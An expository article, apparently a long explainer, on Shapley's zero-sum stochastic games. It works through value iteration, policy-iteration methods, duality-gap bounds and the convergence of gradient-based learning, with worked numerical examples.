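# Shapley's two-player zero-sum stochastic games and whether gradient-based learning converges in them

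## What is a two-player zero-sum stochastic game, and what counts as learning it?

A two-player zero-sum stochastic game is a contest between two opponents over many rounds. Each round starts in one of several states. Both players choose an action at the same time, and player 2 pays player 1 an amount that depends on the state and the two actions (if the amount is negative, player 1 pays). The state and actions also determine the probabilities of the next state. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille call the model the first general dynamic model of a game in their retrospective, *Stochastic games* (2015). Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, call it a Markov game and use it as a standard setting for learners that compete.

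Two other ideas associated with Shapley are separate from the stochastic games covered here. One is the Shapley value, which Krell (2023), in *The Evolution of Lloyd Shapley's Game Theory in 8 Steps*, describes as a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. The other is a three-by-three game from 1964 in which fictitious play cycles. In fictitious play, each player always best-responds to how often the opponent has chosen each action in the past.

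### One round: the matrix game

A matrix game lasts a single round. Player 1 picks a row of a table, player 2 picks a column without seeing the row, and player 2 pays player 1 the number where they cross. Suppose each player picks A or B, and player 1 receives 1 if the picks match and 0 if they differ. No fixed pick is safe for either player, because player 2 can avoid paying if it predicts player 1's pick, and player 1 can collect 1 if it predicts player 2's.

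Both players therefore do better to randomize. A mixed strategy gives a probability to each action. If player 1 uses the mixed strategy $x$, player 2 uses $y$, and $M$ is the payoff table, the expected payment is

$$x^\top M y=\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,M_{ab}\,y(b).$$

In the matching game, player 1 can toss a fair coin and collect 1/2 on average whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can also toss a fair coin, and then pays 1/2 on average whatever player 1 does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees meet in this way in every matrix game with finitely many actions:

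$$\max_x\min_y x^\top M y=\min_y\max_x x^\top M y.$$

The left side is the highest expected payoff player 1 can guarantee when player 2 knows player 1's mixed strategy and plays a best response. The right side is the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1 when player 1 knows player 2's mixed strategy and does the same. The two sides are equal, and this number is the value of the matrix game. A mixed strategy that guarantees it is optimal. The two sides can differ if players can't randomize. In the matching game with fixed actions, player 1 could guarantee only 0, while player 2 could only keep player 1's payoff from exceeding 1.

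### Many rounds: states, policies and discounting

A stochastic game has one such table for each state $s$ in a finite set. If the players choose actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, player 1 receives $r(s,a,b)$ and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$. The players' choices thus affect both the current payment and the table they face next. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, describe the resulting trade-off between high rewards now and states that promise high rewards later. If player 2 has only one action in every state, the model reduces to a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single learner in a changing environment.

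A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, distinguishes policies that use the whole history of play, those that use only the current state and the round number, and stationary policies, which use only the current state. If everyone knows which round is the last, good play usually depends on the time left. Shapley's games have no known last round, and he proved that each player has an optimal stationary policy. From here on, "policy" therefore means a stationary policy, with $x(a\mid s)$ the probability that player 1 picks $a$ in state $s$ and $y(b\mid s)$ the probability that player 2 picks $b$ in state $s$.

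A game with no last round also needs a total payoff that stays finite. In Shapley's original version, the game has a positive chance of stopping after every round, whatever the players do, and the total is the plain sum of the payments (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012, *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games*). Most recent work instead multiplies the payment $k$ rounds ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

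Discounting and random stopping are equivalent. If the game continues with probability $\gamma$ after each round, the players reach the round $k$ steps ahead with probability $\gamma^k$, so its payment has the same weight in the expected sum as under discounting. A game with random stopping can also be converted into a discounted one, even if the chance of stopping varies with the state and the actions. Let $\zeta<1$ be the smallest stopping probability in the game and set $\gamma=1-\zeta$. Add an end state that the players never leave and where all payments are zero. Then divide every original transition probability by $\gamma$ and send the remaining probability to the end state. Discounting by $\gamma$ restores each original transition to its old weight.

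The smallest stopping probability $\zeta$ also bounds the expected total payment. If no single payment exceeds $m$ in size, the expected total is at most $m+(1-\zeta)m+(1-\zeta)^2m+\dots=m/\zeta$ (Kalogiannis 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*). With $\gamma=0.99$, the game lasts a hundred rounds on average, and the expected total can be a hundred times the largest payment. Attia and Oliu-Barton multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a weighted average per round, so error bounds from papers with different conventions must be converted before they can be compared.

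The value function gives the expected total for player 1 when play starts in state $s$ and the players follow $x$ and $y$:

$$V^{x,y}(s)=\bar r_0+\gamma\,\bar r_1+\gamma^2\,\bar r_2+\dots,$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the average payment $k$ rounds after a start in $s$.

Nobody has to add up an infinite series to find it. The total from $s$ equals the payment now plus the discounted total from wherever the game goes next:

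$$V^{x,y}(s)=\sum_{a,b}x(a\mid s)\,y(b\mid s)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^{x,y}(s')\Big].$$

With fixed policies this is one linear equation per state, and Farina's notes prove that the system has exactly one solution whenever $\gamma<1$.

### An example with one state

In the matching game, each player picks A or B, and player 1 receives 1 from player 2 if the picks match and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that if both pick A, they play again with probability 1/2, and after any other pair of picks the game ends. Equivalently, the game has discount factor $\gamma=1/2$, the pair A, A leads back to the same state, and every other pair leads to an end state that pays nothing.

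Let $x$ and $y$ now stand for the probabilities with which player 1 and player 2 pick A. The picks match with probability $xy+(1-x)(1-y)$. With probability $xy/2$ the players start afresh, and the expected total is again $V(x,y)$. So

$$V(x,y)=xy+(1-x)(1-y)+\tfrac12\,xy\,V(x,y),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V(x,y)=\frac{1-x-y+2xy}{1-xy/2}.$$

If both players always pick A, player 1 receives 2 on average, which is the upper bound $m/\zeta$ for this game. The extra rule makes a match on A better for player 1, and worse for player 2, than a match on B, because another round with a payoff may follow.

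### How far a pair of policies is from equilibrium

A pair $(x^\star,y^\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own policy while the other stands still. In symbols, for every state $s$,

$$\max_{x}V^{x,y^\star}(s)=V^{x^\star,y^\star}(s)=\min_{y}V^{x^\star,y}(s).$$

Shapley's theorem ensures that such a pair exists. There may be several, but they all give the same total $V^\star(s)$, the value of the game from state $s$. Player 1 can guarantee at least this total, and player 2 can keep player 1 from getting more.

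It is tempting to judge a learner by how close its winnings come to the value, but this can mislead. In the one-round matching game, let player 1 toss a fair coin while player 2 always picks A. The average payment is 1/2, exactly the value, and yet player 1 could double it by always picking A. The duality gap avoids the problem by asking what each player could still gain. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, defines it as

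$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y)=\max_s\Big\{\max_{x'}V^{x',y}(s)-\min_{y'}V^{x,y'}(s)\Big\}.$$

The difference in braces is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The gap is the largest value of this sum over all starting states, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Two policies with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ form an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium.

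In the example game, suppose both players pick A half the time. Player 1 expects $V(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=4/7$, or about 0.571. Player 1 could raise this to 2/3 by always picking A, and player 2 could lower it to 1/2 by always picking B. The gap between these two values is $2/3-1/2=1/6$, so picking A half the time is not optimal for either player here, although it is in the one-round game.

### Gradient steps

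Gradient-based learners start from some pair of policies and improve it by small steps. Each player treats the expected total as a function of its own probabilities, with the opponent's policy fixed, and moves in the direction of fastest improvement. If the game has several states, the players usually work with the average of $V^{x,y}(s)$ over a distribution of starting states. Writing $V(x,y)$ for that average, one round of steps is

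$$x_{t+1}=\mathcal{P}\big(x_t+\eta\,\nabla_xV(x_t,y_t)\big),\qquad y_{t+1}=\mathcal{P}\big(y_t-\eta\,\nabla_yV(x_t,y_t)\big).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. A step can produce numbers that are no longer probabilities, so the projection $\mathcal{P}$ replaces them with the nearest valid policy. In gradient descent-ascent (GDA), both players take such steps at once.

In the example game, each policy is a single number, and projection clips it to $[0,1]$. At $x=y=1/2$, both derivatives of $V$ equal 8/49. With $\eta=0.1$, player 1 raises its probability of A to about 0.516 and player 2 lowers its own to about 0.484. The gap falls from 0.167 to about 0.154. This improvement is weak evidence of where the path ends, since plain GDA with equal learning rates can cycle even in matrix games.

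The exact gradient depends on the opponent's policy and on the rules, which a player may not know. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, let each player estimate it from its own play with a formula called REINFORCE. After an episode (one play of the game from start to stop), the player adds up the gradients of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actions it took, and multiplies the sum by its total payoff. The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy, because the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so an action with probability 0.01 enters with a factor of 100. Players usually reduce this noise by choosing actions uniformly at random a small fraction of the time, which keeps every probability away from zero. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021)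 uses the same method for a class of games in which a single function tracks every player's gain from a change of policy.

### Regret, averages and the last iterate

Regret is a measure for one player at a time. Over $T$ rounds of learning, player 1's regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(x,y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(x_t,y_t),$$

the amount by which the best fixed policy in hindsight would have beaten the policies it used. Suppose that in a hundred rounds of the one-round matching game player 2 picked A sixty times, and player 1 matched it forty-five times. Always picking A would have brought 60, so player 1's regret is 15, or 0.15 per round. A no-regret method drives the regret per round to zero against any sequence of opposing policies. The idea comes from online learning, in which a single player adapts to an environment that may change adversarially.

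Regret compares a player with the opponents it met, whereas convergence concerns the pair of policies. Average-iterate convergence means that the gap of the averages $\bar x_T=\frac1T\sum_t x_t$ and $\bar y_T=\frac1T\sum_t y_t$ goes to zero, and last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the current pair $(x_T,y_T)$ goes to zero. In the one-round matching game, the gap is $|x-\tfrac12|+|y-\tfrac12|$. If the two policies circle the point $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ forever at a distance of 0.3, their averages approach equilibrium while the gap of the current policies never drops below 0.3. Average-iterate convergence may be enough for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium, but it is of little use to a player who must play each round with the current policy.

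Some theorems bound the average gap over all rounds, a guarantee that falls between these two. If that average is at most $\varepsilon$, at most a tenth of the rounds can have a gap above $10\varepsilon$, so most of the policies are good, though the last one may not be.

How fast the gap shrinks also matters. If it shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/4}$, halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds, while at a rate of $1/t$ it takes only twice as many. A linear rate is far faster than either, because the gap falls by a constant factor in every step.

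Convergence alone does not require a learner to exploit a weak opponent, because the gap would be zero throughout if both players always used equilibrium policies. In the example game, player 1's equilibrium policy collects about 0.56 on average against an opponent who always picks A, while always picking A collects 2. Player 1 would therefore accumulate regret against this opponent by always playing the equilibrium policy. Zhang also requires rationality, meaning that if the opponent's policy converges, the learner's policy must approach a best response to it.

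### What the players see

Whether a method converges depends heavily on the information available to each player. With full information, a player learns after each round what each of its actions would have yielded against the opponent's current policy, or has the exact gradient. In sampled play, the player sees only the states, actions and payments that occurred. Under bandit feedback, it sees the payment for the action it took and nothing about the alternatives. Learning is uncoupled if each player also does not see the opponent's actions or policy, and the players exchange no messages and share no random numbers.

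In the example game, suppose both players mix evenly and in some round player 1 picks A while player 2 picks B.

| Setting | What player 1 learns from the round |
|---|---|
| Full information | A is worth 9/14 on average against player 2's current policy, and B is worth 1/2 |
| Sampled play with both actions visible | A met B, the payment was 0, the game ended |
| Uncoupled learning with bandit feedback | A brought 0, the game ended |

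If player 1 knew the rules, they could work out from the zero that player 2 had picked B. Uncoupled learning is therefore a real restriction mainly because the players do not know the payments or transition probabilities in advance. Even so, the two could follow a prearranged schedule of actions, reconstruct the whole game from the payments and solve it privately. Daskalakis and colleagues rule this out by allowing each player to store only a constant number of past plays and policies, though they concede that this limit is hard to state precisely. Their own method still requires the players to agree beforehand, but only on which of them takes the larger steps.

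Settings also differ in whether play restarts. Daskalakis and colleagues let the players begin a new episode each time the game stops, from a state drawn from a fixed distribution. Zhang's players follow one unbroken sequence of states, and they get few chances to learn how to act in states that come up rarely. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies how fast the last iterate can converge in matrix games, which have no states, with uncoupled learning and bandit feedback.

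## What did Shapley prove?

Shapley proved that the game has a value from every starting state, and that each player can secure this value with a strategy that depends only on the current state. His proof, published in October 1953 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, also gives a procedure for computing the value to any accuracy. Attia and Oliu-Barton date the main theorem for games without discounting, by Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman, to 1982.

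Von Neumann's theorem for matrix games already covered any game with a fixed number of rounds. Vrieze explains in *Stochastic Games, Practical Motivation and the Orderfield Property for Special Classes* that each player has finitely many complete plans for such a game, so the whole game can be written as a single large table. With no last round, there are infinitely many plans, and the theorem no longer applies directly. Shapley solved this by using one number per state to represent all future play from that state.

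### The local game and the Shapley operator

Suppose the players have an estimate $w(s)$ of what the game is worth to player 1 from each state $s$. The choice they face in state $s$ then becomes an ordinary matrix game, the local game, with entries

$$M_s(w)_{ab}=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,w(s').$$

Each entry is the payment now plus the discounted estimate of what follows. By von Neumann's theorem, the local game has a value. The Shapley operator $T$ replaces each estimate by that value:

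$$(Tw)(s)=\max_{x}\min_{y}\;x^\top M_s(w)\,y.$$

If player 2 has only one action, $T$ reduces to the operator Richard Bellman used in dynamic programming, the standard method for a single decision-maker. Zhang and others therefore also call $T$ the Bellman operator in the two-player case.

The example game continues only after A, A, with probability 1/2, so a single number $w$ describes the future, and the local game is:

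| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | $1+w/2$ | 0 |
| Player 1 picks B | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 does best by picking A with the probability $p$ at which both columns yield the same amount, $p(1+w/2)=1-p$. This gives $p=1/(2+w/2)$, and the value of the local game is

$$T(w)=1-p=\frac{1+w/2}{2+w/2}.$$

If $w$ is the value of the game, then $T(w) = w$, because the game's value equals the value of playing one round and then continuing. Shapley had to show that such a fixed point exists, that it is unique, and that a player can guarantee it.

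### Why there is exactly one fixed point

The proof begins with a fact about single matrix games. Let two tables $B$ and $C$ of the same shape differ by at most $d$ in every entry, and let $x$ be optimal for player 1 in $B$. An expected payment is an average of entries, so it differs by at most $d$ between the two tables. Player 1 can therefore use $x$ in $C$ and still be sure of $\mathrm{val}(B)-d$. The same argument with the tables exchanged gives

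$$|\mathrm{val}(B)-\mathrm{val}(C)|\le\max_{a,b}|B_{ab}-C_{ab}|.$$

Raising the A, A entry of the matching game from 1 to 1.25, for instance, raises the value only from 0.5 to 0.556.

Now take two estimates $w$ and $w'$. Their local games contain the same immediate payments and differ only in the discounted future, which is $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the estimates. No entry can therefore differ by more than $\gamma$ times the largest difference between $w$ and $w'$ in any state. Writing $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ for the largest absolute value over all states,

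$$\|Tw-Tw'\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|w-w'\|_\infty.$$

A contraction is a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1. In Shapley's 1953 notation, which Kalogiannis follows, the factor is one minus the smallest stopping probability. In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin uses two properties of $T$ to prove that it is a contraction. If $w$ does not fall in any state, neither does $Tw$, and if $w$ rises by a constant $c$ in every state, $Tw$ rises by $\gamma c$ in every state.

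A contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point. Suppose we apply $T$ repeatedly, starting from any estimate. If the first application changes the estimate by $c$, the second changes it by at most $\gamma c$, the third by at most $\gamma^2c$, and so on. The changes after step $k$ add up to at most $\gamma^kc/(1-\gamma)$, so the estimates converge to a limit $w^\star$ with $Tw^\star=w^\star$. If there were two fixed points at distance $d$, applying $T$ to both would give $d\le\gamma d$, which is possible only for $d=0$.

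This repeated application of $T$ is value iteration. In the example it runs as follows.

| Applications of $T$ | Estimate | Distance from the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5616 |
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.0616 |
| 2 | 5/9 ≈ 0.5556 | 0.0060 |
| 3 | 23/41 ≈ 0.5610 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 105/187 ≈ 0.5615 | 0.00006 |

If the estimate starts at 0, then after $k$ applications it equals the value of the same game limited to $k$ rounds. The matching game therefore has value 1/2 when limited to one round and 5/9 when limited to two.

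The distance falls about tenfold per step, although the theorem guarantees only that it at least halves. The estimate $w$ appears only in the A, A entry of the table, and near the solution both players pick A in only about 19% of rounds. Each step therefore multiplies an error in $w$ by about 0.19 × 1/2. If the game continued with probability 1/2 after every pair of actions, not just A, A, the operator would be $T(w)=1/2+w/2$ and the error would exactly halve. With $\gamma=0.99$, halving the error can take 69 steps, and faster solvers exist.

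One doesn't need to know $w^\star$ to judge how close an estimate is. The distance from $w$ to $w^\star$ is at most the distance from $w$ to $Tw$ plus the distance from $Tw$ to $w^\star$, and the latter is at most $\gamma$ times the distance being bounded. Hence

$$\|w-w^\star\|_\infty\le\frac{\|Tw-w\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example, $T$ moves the estimate 0.5610 by about 0.0005, so the fixed point lies within 0.0010 of it.

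### Why the fixed point is the value of the whole game

Solving the fixed-point equation doesn't by itself prove that a player can guarantee the resulting value. In a long game, an opponent might remember every earlier state and action, change its habits over time, or look for patterns. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, calls a rule that can depend on this history a behaviour strategy. Shapley's policies seem weak by comparison because they depend only on the current state.

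Let player 1 use the policy $x^\star$ that is optimal in the local game $M_s(w^\star)$ at every state $s$. Suppose play reaches state $s_k$ in round $k$ after some history. Whatever rule player 2 follows, the rule and the history together produce some set of probabilities for its next action, which is just a mixed strategy in the local game. Against every mixed strategy, $x^\star$ guarantees the local value, which is $w^\star(s_k)$. So if $r_k$ is the payment in round $k$,

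$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_k+\gamma\,w^\star(s_{k+1})\mid\text{history}\big]\ge w^\star(s_k).$$

Multiply the inequality for round $k$ by $\gamma^k$, average over histories, and add up the first $n$ rounds. The term $\gamma\,w^\star(s_1)$ from round 0 cancels against the right-hand side of round 1, and the same happens between all later rounds. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{n-1}\big]\ge w^\star(s_0)-\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[w^\star(s_n)].$$

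The last term vanishes as $n$ grows because $w^\star$ is bounded, so player 1 collects at least $w^\star(s_0)$ on average against any opponent. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $w^\star(s_0)$ by playing $y^\star$, the policy that is optimal in each local game. The two bounds are equal, so $w^\star$ is the value function $V^\star$, and $(x^\star,y^\star)$ is a Nash equilibrium even if either player can switch to a strategy with unlimited memory.

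In the example, the fixed point satisfies $w(2+w/2)=1+w/2$, or $w^2+3w-2=0$. The positive solution is

$$V^\star=\frac{\sqrt{17}-3}{2}\approx0.5616,\qquad p^\star=1-V^\star\approx0.4384.$$

The table is symmetric, so player 2 also picks A with probability 0.4384. Player 1 gets 1.28 from a match on A and 1 from a match on B, yet picks A less than half the time. If player 1 picked A more often, player 2 would switch to B and lower player 1's expected payoff.

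Player 2 has no better reply. If it always picks B, player 1's expected total is $1-p^\star\approx0.5616$. If it always picks A, the expected total $W$ satisfies $W=p^\star(1+W/2)$, which gives 0.5616 again. Remembering past rounds doesn't help either. A player 2 who reaches the tenth round knows that both players have picked A nine times in a row, but player 1 still draws its next action with the same probabilities, so player 2 expects to lose the same amount with either reply.

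The argument also holds with small errors. If player 1's policy falls short of the local value by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the total shortfall is at most $\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, as Sorin's version of the theorem states.

The proof depends on the zero-sum assumption, because $T$ makes sense only if each local game has a single value. When the players' interests are not opposed, a local game can have several equilibria with different payoffs. Sorin shows that finite discounted games with any number of players still have an equilibrium in stationary policies. But that proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which shows that an equilibrium exists without giving a convergent procedure like value iteration.

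### An irrational value from whole-number payoffs

All payments in the example are 0 or 1 and the only chance event has probability 1/2, but the value contains $\sqrt{17}$. A matrix game with rational entries, by contrast, always has a rational value and optimal strategies with rational probabilities. Vrieze's chapter describes a two-state game with simple data whose value is $\sqrt8/5$, and traces the irrationality to the equations that define the fixed point. These equations are nonlinear because they multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values. In the first example, the nonlinear term is $p\,w/2$.

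The value becomes rational if the game instead continues with probability 1/2 whenever player 2 picks A, whatever player 1 picks. The first row of the local game is still $1+w/2$ and 0, but the second row becomes $w/2$ and 1. Player 1 now equalizes the columns by setting $p+w/2=1-p$, and the value is again $w=1-p$, so $p=1/3$ and $w=2/3$. Vrieze shows that the value is always rational in discounted games with rational data where one player alone controls the transitions. One example is a game in which an inspector chooses which site to visit next while a violator tries to guess the choice.

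Avrachenkov, Ejov and colleagues prove in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Games over the Field of Real Algebraic Numbers* that if the data are fractions, each value is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Their method constructs such a polynomial in finitely many steps. In the example, one such polynomial is $w^2+3w-2$. A program that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides can approach an irrational value but never reach it. Value iteration in the example produces the fractions 1/2, 5/9, 23/41 and so on. Vrieze regards this as harmless under discounting, where an approximate solution is nearly as good as an exact one.

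### From local accuracy to the duality gap

A learner has neither the exact value function nor exactly optimal policies. It has an estimate $w$ and a pair of policies $(x,y)$, all of them somewhat wrong, and the question is how far the pair is from equilibrium in the whole game. Two quantities that refer to one round at a time are enough to bound the answer. One is the largest duality gap in any local game,

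$$\Delta(x,y;w)=\max_s\Big\{\max_{u}u^\top M_s(w)\,y_s-\min_{v}x_s^\top M_s(w)\,v\Big\},$$

where $x_s$ and $y_s$ are the players' mixed strategies in state $s$. The other is the Bellman residual $\|Tw-w\|_\infty$, the amount by which the estimate fails to reproduce itself. Together they give

$$\mathrm{Gap}(x,y)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\Delta(x,y;w)+\|Tw-w\|_\infty\Big).$$

Zhang states the same bound with the constant $2/(1-\gamma)^2$, because the estimates and local games in that paper are smaller by a factor of $1-\gamma$.

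To derive it, fix player 2's policy $y$ and let player 1 look for the best reply. This is a game with only one active player, and the operator for it is

$$(T_yw)(s)=\max_u u^\top M_s(w)\,y_s.$$

Shapley's reasoning applies to $T_y$ unchanged. It has one fixed point, the most that player 1 can earn against $y$, which is $\max_{x'}V^{x',y}$.

Write $e$ for the sum $\Delta(x,y;w)+\|Tw-w\|_\infty$. In every local game, the best reply to $y_s$ earns at most $\Delta$ more than the local value, so in every state

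$$T_yw\le Tw+\Delta\le w+e.$$

Apply $T_y$ once more. Sorin's two properties hold for $T_y$ as well, so adding $e$ to the estimate adds only $\gamma e$ to the result, and $T_y(T_yw)\le T_yw+\gamma e\le w+e+\gamma e$. Each further application adds another power of $\gamma$, and in the limit

$$\max_{x'}V^{x',y}\le w+\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that if player 1 uses $x$, player 2 cannot push the total below $w-e/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting one bound from the other gives the inequality.

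Neither quantity alone is enough to bound the true duality gap. Suppose both players in the example ignore the future and set $w=0$. Their local game is then the one-round matching game, which picking A half the time solves exactly, so $\Delta=0$. But the residual is $T(0)-0=0.5$, and the pair's true duality gap is 1/6. With the exact value function, the residual is zero, but the true duality gap can still be large if the players' policies are bad replies to each other in the local games.

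The bound can be much larger than the true gap. Here it is 4 × 0.5 = 2, twelve times as large. The bound becomes more useful as the estimate improves. After three steps of value iteration, the estimate is 0.5610, and the optimal strategy in its local game picks A with probability 0.4385. The local gap is zero and the residual is 0.0005, so the bound is about 0.002, while the true gap is about 0.00015.

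The inequality divides learning into two parts. The players have to learn a matrix game at each state while also improving the estimates $w$, which changes the game they are learning. Zhang designs an algorithm around this division, updating $w$ slowly enough for the policies to keep up. The guarantee is weaker when the future matters a great deal. With $\gamma=0.99$ the constant is 200, so a local gap of 0.001 and a residual of 0.001 together guarantee only that the duality gap is at most 0.4.

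## How are these games solved when the rules are known?

A computer given every payment and transition probability can calculate the value and optimal policies without playing any rounds. The amount of computation this takes is the benchmark for learning methods, which start with less information.

### The cost of value iteration

The cost of value iteration, the repeated use of the Shapley operator $T$, is the number of steps times the cost of one step.

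In each step the computer solves one matrix game per state. It can do so by linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here it looks for probabilities $x$ and the largest number $v$ such that every column pays player 1 at least $v$ on average. Suppose there are $S$ states, and the players have $A$ and $B$ actions with $A\ge B$. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2025), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, bound the work per step by a multiple of

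$$S^2AB+S\,(A+B)^{1.5}A^2\log(1/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the error allowed in each matrix game. The logarithm means that extra digits cost extra arithmetic. OpenAI removed this dependence in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts among the two big open problems in optimization that the company settled that week. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic operations is a polynomial in the size of the table, however many digits its entries have.

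The main obstacle with value iteration is the number of steps. Each step multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so cutting the error tenfold can take about $2.3/(1-\gamma)$ steps. That is 22 steps for $\gamma=0.9$, 230 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 2,300 for $\gamma=0.999$. The discount factor $\gamma=1-2^{-50}$ takes only about fifty binary digits to store, but value iteration can then take some 780 trillion steps to halve the error. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, make the general point that the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the game's description.

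### Policy iteration

Value iteration solves a matrix game for every state at each step, but uses the solutions for only one round. Policy iteration makes more use of them by computing the payoffs the players would get if they kept the resulting policies forever.

The version named after Hoffman and Karp, who published it in 1966, evaluates one player's policy at a time. Given an estimate $w$, the computer solves the local games and keeps player 1's policy $x$. It then finds player 2's best reply to $x$ in the whole game. The resulting total, which $x$ guarantees player 1, becomes the new estimate. Hoffman and Karp worked on a somewhat different class of stochastic games. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010) credits Rao and colleagues with apparently the first description of the method for discounted games.

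The method always converges, and a short argument shows why. Let $w_k$ be what the current policy guarantees, and let $T^{x}$ be the operator for the game in which player 1 is committed to $x$ and only player 2 chooses. The new policy $x_{k+1}$ is optimal in the local games, so

$$T^{x_{k+1}}w_k=Tw_k\ge w_k.$$

Applying $T^{x_{k+1}}$ again never lowers the estimate, and repeated applications converge to $w_{k+1}$, so $w_{k+1}\ge Tw_k$. The new estimate can't exceed the game's value, because no policy guarantees more than that. One step of Hoffman–Karp therefore gets at least as close to the value as one step of value iteration.

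Hoffman–Karp iteration doesn't always get closer to the value than value iteration does. In the matching game where play continues with probability 1/2 after A, A, both methods give the estimates 1/2, 5/9 and 23/41 when started from $w=0$. Player 2's best reply to each Hoffman–Karp policy is to pick B every time, which ends the game after one round, so there are no later rounds to evaluate. Each evaluation also takes a lot of computation, because finding the best reply means solving a Markov decision process over all the states.

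In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak avoided that extra computation. Their method takes both players' policies from the local games and computes the total if both players use them forever. This takes one linear equation per state, with no optimization. In the matching game, both players pick A half the time in the local game for $w=0$, and the total is $V(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)=4/7$. For $w=4/7$, the probability is 7/16, and the next estimate is $260/463\approx0.561555$, with an error of 0.000002. Value iteration needs six steps to get this close.

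The speed comes from Newton's method, which solves an equation by following tangents. Near the current estimate, the Shapley operator $T$ behaves like the linear operator of the two policies just found, and the method jumps to the fixed point of that linear operator. If only player 1 has choices, $T$ is a maximum of linear maps and therefore convex, so its tangents lie below it and the estimates rise steadily to the value. With two players, $T$ combines maxima with minima and is in general neither convex nor concave, so this argument does not apply.

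### A game in which the fast method cycles

Van der Wal showed in 1978 that the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak method can cycle forever, even in a game with one state. In one such game, player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the payments are 3 and 6 in row 1 and 2 and 1 in row 2. The game continues with probability 1/4 after row 1, column 2, and with probability 3/4 after any other pair. Starting from the estimate 0, the method runs as follows.

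| Estimate | Local game, row 1 | Local game, row 2 | Solution | Total if both players repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 6 | 2, 1 | Row 1, column 1 | 3/(1 − 3/4) = 12 |
| 12 | 12, 9 | 11, 10 | Row 2, column 2 | 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 |
| 4 | 6, 7 | 5, 4 | Row 1, column 1 | 12 |

The estimates alternate between 12 and 4 from then on. The value of the game is 8, which the players reach with row 1 and column 2, a pair the method never selects. As a function of $w$, the operator has slope 3/4 up to $w=6$, 1/4 from 6 to 10, and 3/4 again above 10. The fixed point lies on the flatter middle stretch, and a tangent taken on either steep stretch gives a next estimate on the other steep stretch.

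Value iteration avoids this problem. Starting from 0, it produces 3, 5.25, 6.94 and 7.73, approaching the value of 8. Hoffman–Karp finds the value in one step, because player 2's best reply to row 1 is column 2, which limits the total payoff to $6/(1-1/4)=8$.

### A repair that also fails

Filar and Tolwinski proposed a remedy in 1991. They measured the error of an estimate $w$ by summing $((Tw)(s)-w(s))^2$ over all states $s$. Their method computes the same Newton step but takes the full step only if this sum falls by enough. Otherwise it shrinks the step by a fixed factor until the sum does. Because the sum falls in every round, the method can't return to an earlier estimate, and they concluded from this that it must converge.

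The gap in the proof, which Pérolat and colleagues had suspected in 2016, is that a short enough step may not exist. Badger and colleagues found an example with three states and $\gamma=0.6$. In state 2, player 1 receives −1/2 in every round forever, so the state is worth −1.25 to player 1. In state 3, player 1 receives 1/2 in every round, so the state is worth 1.25. In state 1, player 1 receives $-\sqrt2/2$ whatever happens, and player 2 chooses which of the other two states comes next. Player 2 should choose state 2, since it is worth less to player 1.

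At the starting estimate of zero everywhere, however, states 2 and 3 look equally good. Suppose the computer breaks the tie in favour of state 3. The Newton step then lowers the estimate for state 2 and raises that for state 3, which is correct, but it moves the estimate for state 1 as if player 2 were going to state 3. As soon as the estimates move at all, going to state 2 becomes the better choice. If the method takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the step, the sum of squares changes by about

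$$0.12\,\alpha+1.13\,\alpha^2,$$

which is positive for every $\alpha$ above zero. The method tries smaller and smaller fractions and never leaves the first round.

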